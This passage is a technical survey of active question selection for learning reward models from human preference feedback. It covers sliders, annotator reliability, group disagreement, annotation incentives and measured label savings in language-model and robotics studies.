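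A ranking of four texts contains six pairwise comparisons, but it gives only as much information as 3.8 independent ones because the six pairs rely on the same impressions of the texts. Treating them as six independent answers makes confidence intervals about 20% too narrow.

### Ratings and sliders

To give a rating, a person reads one option and scores it. On a five-point scale, the answer carries at most 2.3 bits. A rating also fixes the absolute level of the reward, which no number of comparisons can do. But some people score generously and others harshly. This difference cancels when one person compares two options, but it adds noise to ratings from different people. If leniency varies as much between people as a single person's scores vary by chance, and each person rates only once, a developer needs twice as many ratings to reach the same precision as if everyone were equally lenient.

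With a slider, people can compare two options and also show how strongly they prefer one. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two robot trajectories and a slider that runs from −1 (strong preference for one) to 1 (strong preference for the other). In their model, the slider position is the margin between the two trajectories divided by a limit specific to each person, plus Gaussian noise. When the margin exceeds that limit, the slider is at its end, so the answer shows only that the margin is at least as large as the limit.

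If people make no mistakes, the worst-case error after a given set of questions is provably never larger with a slider than with choices. A slider position short of the end confines the reward weights to a plane, while a choice only confines them to one side of a plane.

To estimate the gain for noisy people, suppose a person perceives the margin plus logistic noise and picks the option that seems better, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. A slider that reports the perceived margin exactly then gives Fisher information of 1/3 about the true margin, whatever its size. A choice gives p(1 − p), so the slider is worth 1.4 choices for the near-tie in the cup example, 3.2 for the clear question and 50 at a margin of 5. As with response times and "cannot tell" answers, most of the extra information comes from clear questions. The gain is smaller if people place the slider imprecisely or if it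 reaches its end.

Wilde and colleagues select questions by information gain or by regret. They report that sliders led to significantly better learning than choices in two user studies with a real robot that served drinks. Their method learns each person's limit along with the reward. This works when one user answers many questions, but when each person in a crowd answers only once, there is no way to tell a strong preference from a tendency to move the slider far.

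### A rationality coefficient for each form

These comparisons assume that people are equally consistent in answering every form of question, which is doubtful. The 17% advantage of ranking four words disappears if people's rationality coefficient is 7% lower when they rank than when they choose, and the 59% advantage of ranking eight disappears if it is 21% lower.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend repeating their calibration, which uses a known reward, for each form of question. They studied comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops, in which a person halts a robot partway through its planned path. Demonstrations were the most informative form when people acted nearly optimally, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people acted very poorly, even if the same coefficient applied to both. A common method in robotics, which starts with demonstrations and then refines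 the reward with comparisons, can therefore start with the less informative form.

Calibration with an assigned reward may not carry over to questions of taste, because remembering and applying a rule may be harder or easier than consulting one's own preferences. Ghosal and colleagues say they chose this procedure for simplicity, and suggest instead estimating the coefficient from ordinary answers by averaging over the rewards the person might have.

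### When a cheap answer beats an expert one

Respondents differ in consistency too. Liu, Shi and Sun, in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each person a rationality coefficient β for each topic, so that a lawyer can be reliable about contracts and unreliable about music. An answer then contributes β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the information matrix M, where p = σ(βzᵀθ). Their D-optimal rule looks for the combination of question and person with the largest value of

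β²p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z.

They prove that, in large samples, the covariance matrix of the resulting estimate has the smallest possible determinant, and that the estimate is better than those from methods that select only the questions or only the people. The theory assumes the coefficients are known, but in practice a developer has to estimate them from earlier answers, which requires a record of who gave each answer.

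The factor β²p(1 − p) can be larger for a novice than for an expert. Suppose the novice has β = 0.5 and the expert has β = 2. The table shows how much each person's answer reveals about the margin, and how many novice answers equal one expert answer for two goals. The last column uses the KL divergence from a tie.

| Margin | Information, novice | Information, expert | Expert's worth for measuring the margin | Expert's worth for settling the order |
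|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.071 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 1.6 |

If an expert costs five times as much as a novice, the developer should send near-ties to the expert. For the clear question, with a margin of 5, novices are better value for measuring the margin because only they make enough mistakes to show how strong the preference is. Novices and experts are about equal value for finding which option is preferred.

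The expert's advantage also depends on the pool of available questions. If the designer can make the contrast between two options as large as needed, the best question for a respondent is one where their log-odds of choosing the better option are about 2.4. Everyone's answer to their own best question gives the same information about the reward weight, because a larger contrast makes up for a lower β. Experts are worth paying more for mainly when the important comparisons are close and no clearer question measures the same thing.

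All of this assumes that novices make most of their errors on near-ties. Compared with an attentive person who has β = 1, someone who instead clicks at random half the time gives a quarter of the information on the near-tie but only an eighth on the clear question, where random clicks hide the few informative errors. Cheap respondents are therefore a good choice for clear questions if they find the options hard to tell apart, but not if they aren't reading.

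### Deciding when to ask anyone

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds the price of an answer and the option of not asking. At each step, the system either acts and receives a reward it cannot see, or pays a chosen person to compare two random items. It uses a tree search to plan several steps ahead, because an answer is only worth buying if enough later actions can benefit. An earlier method, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), chose the person one question at a time and assumed the respondents' coefficients were known.

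One of their examples is about recommending conferences. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the reader, benchmarks 5 and theory 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6. The other has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. Three professors answer for free, with coefficients of 0, 0.01 and 50.

The third professor almost never errs and soon reveals the order of the three categories, but the order doesn't determine which conference is better. If benchmarks were worth 7.5 instead of 5, the order would be the same and the second conference would win. The second professor's error rate does depend on the size of the differences, but measuring one difference with a standard error of 1 would take about 40,000 answers. A less extreme respondent, with a coefficient near 1, would be more useful than either.

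In tests on this task, planning when to ask did better than asking only during a fixed initial period, and choosing a specific person did better than asking an unspecified one. Freedman and colleagues also applied the method to a vaccine-testing problem in which tests are expensive and unreliable. They selected the questions at random and kept the set of possible rewards small enough for exact updating. Their method therefore complements Liu, Shi and Sun's, which chooses the question but treats every answer as equally expensive.

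### Users who may not be paying attention

Chatbot users sometimes see two responses to their own request and click the better one. They know what they wanted, but nobody checks their work, and a developer can't ask them all the same test question. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η prefers it with probability

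1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

A user with η = 1 always answers carefully, while one with η = 0 picks an answer uniformly at random. If both responses came from the same model, μ would be 1/2 and the two users would be indistinguishable. The method uses expectation–maximisation to estimate how attentiveness varies across users, alternating between inferring each user's η and refitting the distribution. It then trains only on attentive users' answers.

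The data alone cannot separate η from μ. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 produces the same answers as a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert labels. Such a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. With 50 labels and a true μ of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.065, roughly a third of the 0.2 gap between μ and 1/2 that the method relies on.

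The method also needs long histories. Distinguishing a fully attentive user from one who answers at random, with a 5% error rate in each direction, takes about 60 comparisons if μ is 0.7 and about 265 if μ is 0.6. A larger gap between the models makes inattention easier to detect, but it also produces more comparisons with predictable answers, which provide less information about the reward.

A more serious problem is that some careful users may prefer the weaker model's style. The formula doesn't account for this preference, so it assigns these users an attentiveness close to zero and the filter removes them.

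### When people really disagree

Freedman and colleagues note that annotators and researchers in three language-model projects disagreed 23% to 37% of the time, although those projects modelled all the feedback as coming from one person. Their own method and Liu, Shi and Sun's both assume a single shared reward and attribute disagreement to differences in reliability. If a minority wants the opposite of what the majority wants, its members will get reliability coefficients near zero when the model is fitted to the majority's reward, and a design that selects informative respondents will stop selecting them.

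Repeating a few questions later in the session helps distinguish careless people from dissenters, because careless people contradict their earlier answers about half the time, while dissenters mostly repeat them.

Anonymous pairwise answers can't make this distinction. Imagine three populations judging options A, B and C:

- Half the people rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A.
- All six possible rankings are equally common.
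- Everyone is indifferent and guesses.

In all three populations, every comparison splits 50–50, so more answers of the same kind would never show which population is real. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats this as a basic ambiguity, because disagreement may reflect lasting differences between people, ties that a forced choice conceals, or both.

Changing the form of the question can distinguish the three populations in the example. If people pick the best of three, nobody in the first population picks B, but a third of the second does. A "cannot tell" button identifies the third population. Linking two answers from the same person also distinguishes the populations, because among those who choose A over B, the share who choose B over C is 100% in the first, 33% in the second and 50% in the third.

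Linked pairs don't solve the general problem. Raheja and Pochhi summarise a result that a finite set of pairwise comparisons cannot identify the distribution of preferences, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work in which Chidambaram and colleagues argue that two-way labels can mix up the signals of different groups and that richer feedback is needed. So although a ranking of four words gains little per second, rankings can reveal something about a population that no number of anonymous comparisons can.

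Pooling the answers also makes the result depend on which options the developer includes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that the average reward cannot be learned from anonymous choices, and that Direct Preference Optimization instead follows the Borda count, which scores a response by how often it wins against the others. Suppose 60% of people rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins if the only options are A and B. If C is added, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so B comes first even though nobody's preferences have changed.

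### Dividing a budget between groups

If people want different things, the developer has to decide whose preferences to learn most accurately. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a dataset in which a language model predicts each person's answers from a profile, and the developer can replace some predictions with real answers. A person's utility U is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them, counting real answers as error-free. Buying an answer that removes an expected error of s raises the total welfare roughly in proportion to

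s × w × (U + ε)^(ρ−1).

Here w is the weight the developer gives to the person's group, ε is a small constant, and ρ controls how much priority goes to people whom the labels represent badly. At ρ = 1 there is no such priority. The experiments use ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, so removing the same error counts 2.5 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.7 as for someone with 0.9. As ρ becomes very negative, the best allocation maximises the lowest utility and the group weights stop mattering.

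Requesting the answer with the largest gain each time is exactly optimal here, because an answer changes only one person's utility and the gains from further answers shrink. But it is optimal only for the estimated errors, which come from three other language models. If all the models are wrong about a group in the same way, the estimated errors for that group are small and it gets few questions.

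The score also has the weakness of uncertainty sampling. A comparison that the person would answer by tossing a coin has an expected error of 0.25. If the model predicts 70% and the true probability is 90%, the expected error is only 0.13, even though this is the case where a real answer could help correct the model. The rule can therefore use much of the budget on people who answer erratically.

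Ding and colleagues used real labels for 20% of the comparisons, giving priority to a target group and to poorly represented people. Training on the resulting data closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between using only predicted labels and using only real ones. The preferences in these training experiments were synthetic and the "real" answers came from the dataset, so the results show how the rule divides a labeling budget but not how well it works with human respondents.

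### Paying people to make an effort

A respondent's reliability also depends on what they are paid for. Many annotation tools show a model's suggested answer, which the annotator can accept or correct. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) assumes that the suggestion is wrong with probability p and that the annotator's probability of noticing the error rises with their effort e. Effort is unpleasant, and the developer can't see it.

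In the simplest case Yin and colleagues consider, an annotator checking a model's suggestions notices an error with probability e, and the effort costs them e²/2. If each suggestion is wrong with probability p and the developer pays R for each correct answer, the annotator chooses e = pR. Inducing an effort of 0.5 requires a payment of 5 per correct answer if 10% of suggestions are wrong, and 50 if 1% are wrong. The payment rises because an annotator gains less by checking a more accurate model. They prove that the required payment grows without limit as p approaches zero under any scheme based only on accuracy, including spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other annotators.

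Their remedy is to plant wrong suggestions in a random share of tasks and pay a bonus for correcting them. If 10% of tasks are planted and the bonus is 5, the annotator again chooses an effort of 0.5, however accurate the model is. The expected bonus is only 0.25 per task. The developer must know the right answers to the planted tasks and make them look like ordinary ones, and learns nothing new from them. The researchers also choose the share of planted tasks and the questions together, within one budget, and report smaller errors than with ordinary active learning or audits alone at the same cost.

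Low effort damages preference data more when annotators accept a suggestion than when they guess. Suppose annotators choose the upright cup 88% of the time when they check a task, but they check only half the tasks and the model always suggests the other option. If they guessed on the rest, they would still choose the upright cup 69% of the time overall. If they accepted the suggestion instead, they would choose it 44% of the time, so a majority vote would give the wrong order and more votes would make that order look more certain. The response model then needs a term for copying, and the planted tasks can be used to estimate how often annotators copy.

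For questions of taste, planted tasks need a clear answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values. For example, a task can include a response with half its sentences deleted. Paying people to agree with the majority is a poor substitute because it rewards them for predicting what others will say, which removes from the data the disagreement the developer wanted to measure.

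## Measured savings with language models and robots

Active selection saves answers if it reaches the same quality with fewer answers than random questions would need. Many studies instead report the difference in quality after equal numbers of answers, and the two measures can give very different impressions. Suppose that with random questions a reward model's error rate is 30% plus 1/√n after n answers, where the 30% comes from inconsistent choices that no model can predict. After 10,000 answers the error rate is 31%. If selected questions bring it to 30.8% with the same number of answers, random questions would need 15,625 answers to match that. Selection has then saved 36% of the answers, although it lowered the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

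### Language models

Dwaracherla and colleagues made an early case for large savings in questions in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote the responses, and a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro stood in for the human rater. They wanted the simulated rater to be more complex than the model learning from it, as real people are. Their best method, double Thompson sampling, draws two reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far and asks the rater to compare the responses that each one rates highest. It reached high performance with far fewer questions than asking about random pairs of responses.

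The same group reported a much bigger effect in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). With Google's Gemma models, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the result of conventional training on 200,000. But the conventional method collected all its labels before training, while the new one kept updating the language model, collected labels on its latest responses, and used a different training rule, so the tenfold saving can't all come from better questions. The group also estimates, by extrapolation, that a million labels could replace a billion.

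The evidence for BAL-PM (Melo et al., 2024) is better in one respect, because the answers were previously recorded human choices between summaries. Choosing pairs only by information gain tended to fill the training set with near-duplicates, so BAL-PM adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already labelled. On two datasets, it needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than random selection.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight ways of choosing pairs. They trained a small network on frozen embeddings of prompts and responses and applied D-optimal design with plug-in logistic weights to its last layer. With this method, the network learned faster and its results varied less across five runs than with the others, which included entropy sampling and a batch version of BALD.

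ActiveDPO, the method of Lin et al., computes the gradient of each response's reward with respect to the parameters of the language model, which also serves as the reward model. As the next question, it selects the pair of responses whose gradients differ most in directions that earlier questions haven't covered. This is greedy D-optimal design with gradients as features and without the logistic weights. The table compares the two set-ups.

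| | Shen and colleagues | Lin et al. |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2B and 7B, Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2B, Qwen3 4B, Llama 2 7B |
| Data | Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts | Reddit summaries, long answers to questions |
| Candidates per round | about 20,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
| Labels per round | 125 to 1,000 | 50 |
| Source of answers | public reward models | public reward models |
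| Test of quality | ranking 500 responses per prompt and picking the best | average reward of new responses |

In Lin et al.'s tests, ActiveDPO's responses generally earned higher rewards than those of a model trained on random pairs, although with Llama 2 on Reddit summaries, the methods earned nearly equal rewards by the last round. An older heuristic, which favours pairs with a large estimated difference in reward, did worse than random selection with Llama 2. Both papers present their gains as learning curves, not as a percentage of labels saved. In both, a reward model supplied the labels and also judged the results, so a method can score well by learning the reward model's quirks, even if people don't share them.

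In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) pick an uncertain prompt, then pair the response their system currently rates best with a challenger that could plausibly be better, because comparing two poor responses reveals little about which response is best. They prove that the reward lost on the worst prompt falls like 1/√T after T questions, and they report tests on synthetic preferences. But the general theorem behind this rate assumes too little as stated, because it requires only an upper limit on each question's expected information matrix. A system that asks about one feature once and then only about another meets this requirement but never learns much about the first.

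### Robots and control

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested neural reward models on 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a hand twirling a pen and mazes, with 12 runs per task. Each system started with 8 labelled pairs and then asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000. A Bradley–Terry simulator answered the questions, preferring the worse clip about 5% to 15% of the time.

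The method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network briefly on the starting pairs and finds 200 directions that capture how its parameters moved. It then keeps a Gaussian belief over those directions only. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, updates this belief after each answer without reprocessing earlier ones. The table shows how much choosing questions by information gain improved the score over choosing them at random, for each type of reward model. The score is the average log-likelihood of held-out answers over the session, on a normalised scale.

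| Reward model | Gain from active questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling of the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active questions helped the ensemble most, but the ensemble also had more room to improve. PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble when both used active questions. It follows that PreferenceEKF with random questions beat the ensemble with active ones by about 0.04. A developer who used the ensemble with random questions would gain about 0.16 by switching only the model to PreferenceEKF and 0.12 by switching only to active questions, so the choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of questions.

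Zhou and Biyik also used the learned rewards to train policies, with five runs per task. The policies performed about equally well whichever method had supplied the reward, so the better fit to held-out answers made no visible difference to behaviour. The policies matched or came slightly below those trained on the true reward.

In another test, Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulator with stored choices by crowdworkers. Active questions then did no better than random ones for any of the five reward models, and none of the models predicted the choices well. They think this is probably because the workers wanted different things. The workers may also have answered less like the Bradley–Terry model than the simulator did, but we can't tell these explanations apart because the labels are anonymous.

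Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated 30 users of assistive devices such as exoskeletons. For each question, the user tries a new setting for about two minutes and compares it with the previous one. The system has to learn both how each setting affects the user's body, measured by eight outcomes, and which outcomes the user values. It can't just choose the most informative comparison of outcomes, because the settings that would produce those outcomes are unknown.

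Their method, Boundary Lookahead, works as follows:

1. Find a set of possible settings that the user might find about as good as the last one.
2. For each candidate question, predict the outcome and the user's answer.
3. Update both models as if that had happened.
4. Ask the question that most reduces the expected uncertainty about the answers for the whole set.

Choosing questions at random took 958 answers to bring the error on held-out pairs down to 10%. Information gain took 563 answers (41% fewer) and Boundary Lookahead took 413 (57% fewer). Boundary Lookahead would therefore save a user about 18 hours, but answering its 413 questions would still take nearly 14 hours. On a test without the closest pairs, it reached 10% error after about 50 questions, so most of the 413 questions went toward getting near-ties right.

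El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, report a larger saving for a controller that steadies three masses joined by springs. The answers came from a fixed rule that ranked the motion that settled sooner higher and, in a tie, the one with the smaller peak force. A controller trained on 20 initial labelled pairs and 20 selected questions was about as good as one trained on 300 pairs. By this rule, it did better from 101 of 200 starting positions. When the questions were chosen at random, 40 pairs gave a worse controller.

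However, El Hasnaouy and colleagues fitted the objective twice after every question and kept the version with the better true settling time. They acknowledge that in practice a person would have to compare the two controllers. Even one extra judgement per round would raise the total from 40 to 60 and reduce the saving from 87% to 80%. They also started from a single set of 20 pairs and reported no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the result depends on that set.

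### When random questions do as well

The possible saving depends first on the mix of questions in the pool. In the cup example, the near-tie needs about 260 answers and the clear question about 10. If half the pool resembles each question, random selection needs about 520 answers and the best design needs 270, so no method can save more than 48%. If only 4% of the pool resembles the near-tie, random selection needs about 6,500 answers, and a good design saves 96%. If 96% of the pool resembles the near-tie, random selection is already the best design.

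Strong pretrained features probably reduce the saving. If a language model's internal representation already separates good responses from bad ones, a modest random sample may be enough to fit the weights on that representation. Lin et al. observe that selection methods tend to perform more alike with larger models. But the same features also make selection easier. Shen and colleagues suggest that their last-layer design works because the relation between embeddings and reward is already close to linear, and warn that it depends on informative embeddings.

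Studies seem to disagree about how noise affects the savings from active questions. Lin et al. expect all selection methods to perform similarly on very noisy data, while noise increased the percentage saved in Park and Collins' simulation. If noise reduces the information from every question by the same factor, all methods need more answers but the percentage saved stays the same. The saving can grow if some questions are noisier than others and the system can identify them, which information gain is meant to do. Park and Collins gave their system a response model with an adjustable level of noise. ActiveDPO's score has no term for noise, so it may request labels for pairs that people answer almost at random.

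Large batches can also reduce the saving. Shen and colleagues got better results from their design with 125 labels per round than with 1,000. This may be partly due to their shortcut for choosing a batch, which scores each pair by how much the information in the whole pool would fall without it, then takes the highest-scoring pairs. The shortcut can therefore select two similar pairs that are unusual in the pool, although the second adds little information. Lin et al. avoid this by updating their information matrix after each selection within the batch, before any answers arrive.

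Active selection can also concentrate on the wrong part of the pool. In Park and Collins' simulation, selecting by information gain took more questions than selecting at random when the number of outcomes was highest. They suggest that it favoured regions with little data, where plausible rewards disagree because they extrapolate differently. Text length can also distort the selection. Lin et al. rescale all gradients to the same magnitude because gradient size varies with response length, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the unscaled score favours short or long texts. Rescaling improved the results on questions with long answers.

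The score used to choose questions is another possible cause. When Zhou and Biyik selected questions by disagreement or entropy instead of information gain, active selection no longer improved PreferenceEKF or the last-layer model. Christiano and colleagues' disagreement rule also failed to help in some tasks.

### What simulated and stored answers leave out

A simulator that answers by the Bradley–Terry model can't show what happens when people answer differently. In the lapse example, the respondent answers at random 10% of the time. In a simulator without lapses, questions with a feature difference of 4.8 give 7.5 times as much information as questions with a difference of 1, so a simulated trial would report a saving of 87% for any large number of answers. With lapses, the questions with the larger difference still give the smaller error after 100 answers, but they give the larger error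 after 1,000.

Varying the simulated users helps test whether a method is robust, but only to changes in the features that vary. Park and Collins tried three kinds of user whose bodies and rewards followed different mathematical forms from those the system assumed. After 1,000 questions, the error was between 6.4% and 7.7%, compared with 6.9% for users who matched its assumptions. This is good evidence that the method tolerates an unexpected reward function, but it doesn't test an unexpected way of answering. The comparison also leaves out random questions, so it doesn't show that choosing questions still reduces the number needed. Leaving out outcomes that users cared about did far more damage than including irrelevant ones.

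Simulated respondents also answer questions that people might find strange. Shen and colleagues tried comparisons across prompts, in which the annotator decides whether a response to one request is better than a response to a different request. These comparisons made learning more efficient for all the selection methods, most of all for entropy sampling. A reward model can score any two texts, but a person may have no idea whether a good cake recipe is better than a good summary of a contract, so the gain could shrink or disappear with real annotators.

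Melo and colleagues used stored human labels for BAL-PM, as Zhao and Jun did for their greedy rule, so they didn't have to assume that choices follow a formula. But the respondents answered in an order that the algorithm didn't choose. If the algorithm picks 50 near-ties in a row, the stored answers don't become more careless, as a tired person's might. Stored labels also leave out waiting while the system retrains, skipped questions and people giving up. If the original project dropped pairs that annotators couldn't decide, the remaining questions are also easier than those a live system would face. The simulations of response times and of DAPPER's robot movements also leave out fatigue and waiting.

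### What a fair trial would need

A fair trial would randomly assign live respondents to questions chosen by the selection method or at random, with the same reward model, starting data and fitting method for both groups. The budget should be paid time, including time spent waiting for the next question. Skipped questions and abandoned sessions have to count, because a design that drives away impatient people would otherwise look better than it is. Researchers should measure the result on new comparisons that neither method selected, judged by people who don't know which method produced which response. They would have to run the trial at several budgets to find out how many answers each method needs for the same quality.

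Such a trial has to be large if the expected gain is small. It needs about 900 sessions in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase in the final win rate from 80% to 85% at a 5% significance level.

The UserAlign study on Mechanical Turk comes close to a controlled comparison of chosen and random questions. Its win rates were 3 to 11 percentage points higher than with random pairs, but the system also interpreted the two groups' answers differently. A third group with random pairs and UserAlign's method of interpreting answers would have isolated the effect of the questions. Other live studies, such as those by Bıyık and colleagues and by Toubia and colleagues, had no group with random questions, so their results can't be used to measure savings over random questions.

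### Computing cost and reuse

Selecting questions is only worthwhile if the computing costs less than the labels it saves. Suppose random questions need r times as many labels as selected ones, and each label costs c. Selection then saves money if its computing cost per selected label is below c(r − 1). That limit is half the price of a label for BAL-PM's smaller saving of 33%, and 11% of that price for a saving of 10%.

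The methods need very different amounts of computation. PreferenceEKF took 12.1 minutes with active questions and 9.9 with random ones. On the same task, the model that samples its last layer took 780 minutes with active questions and 572 with random ones, so the wait between questions would be a problem for a live respondent. Shen and colleagues retrain their small network on 10,000 labels in a few minutes on a GPU server. ActiveDPO runs the language model forwards and backwards on 3,000 responses to choose 50 pairs, or 60 responses per label. Lin et al. argue that human labels usually cost far more than this computation, which is plausible for expert annotators but less certain for cheap crowdsourced labels.

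The savings can also disappear when another model reuses the data. Lin et al. fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2B on different texts, then trained both on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for one copy and the worst for the other. This shows that different models can need different data. It doesn't show how badly actively chosen data transfer, because the three datasets were clusters of similar examples. A direct test would select questions with one model, train another on the answers, and compare the result with training on the same number of random questions.

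Even with identical features, a design for one purpose may serve another badly. In the cup example, the sign-oriented design uses only about 11 of its 270 answers on the clear question. Those are enough to show that the person wants the cup upright, but they give a standard error of 0.93 for the strength of that preference, compared with 0.27 if the 270 answers were split evenly. A developer who later needs to know how long a detour the person would accept would need more than 100 further answers to the clear question to match the precision of the even split.
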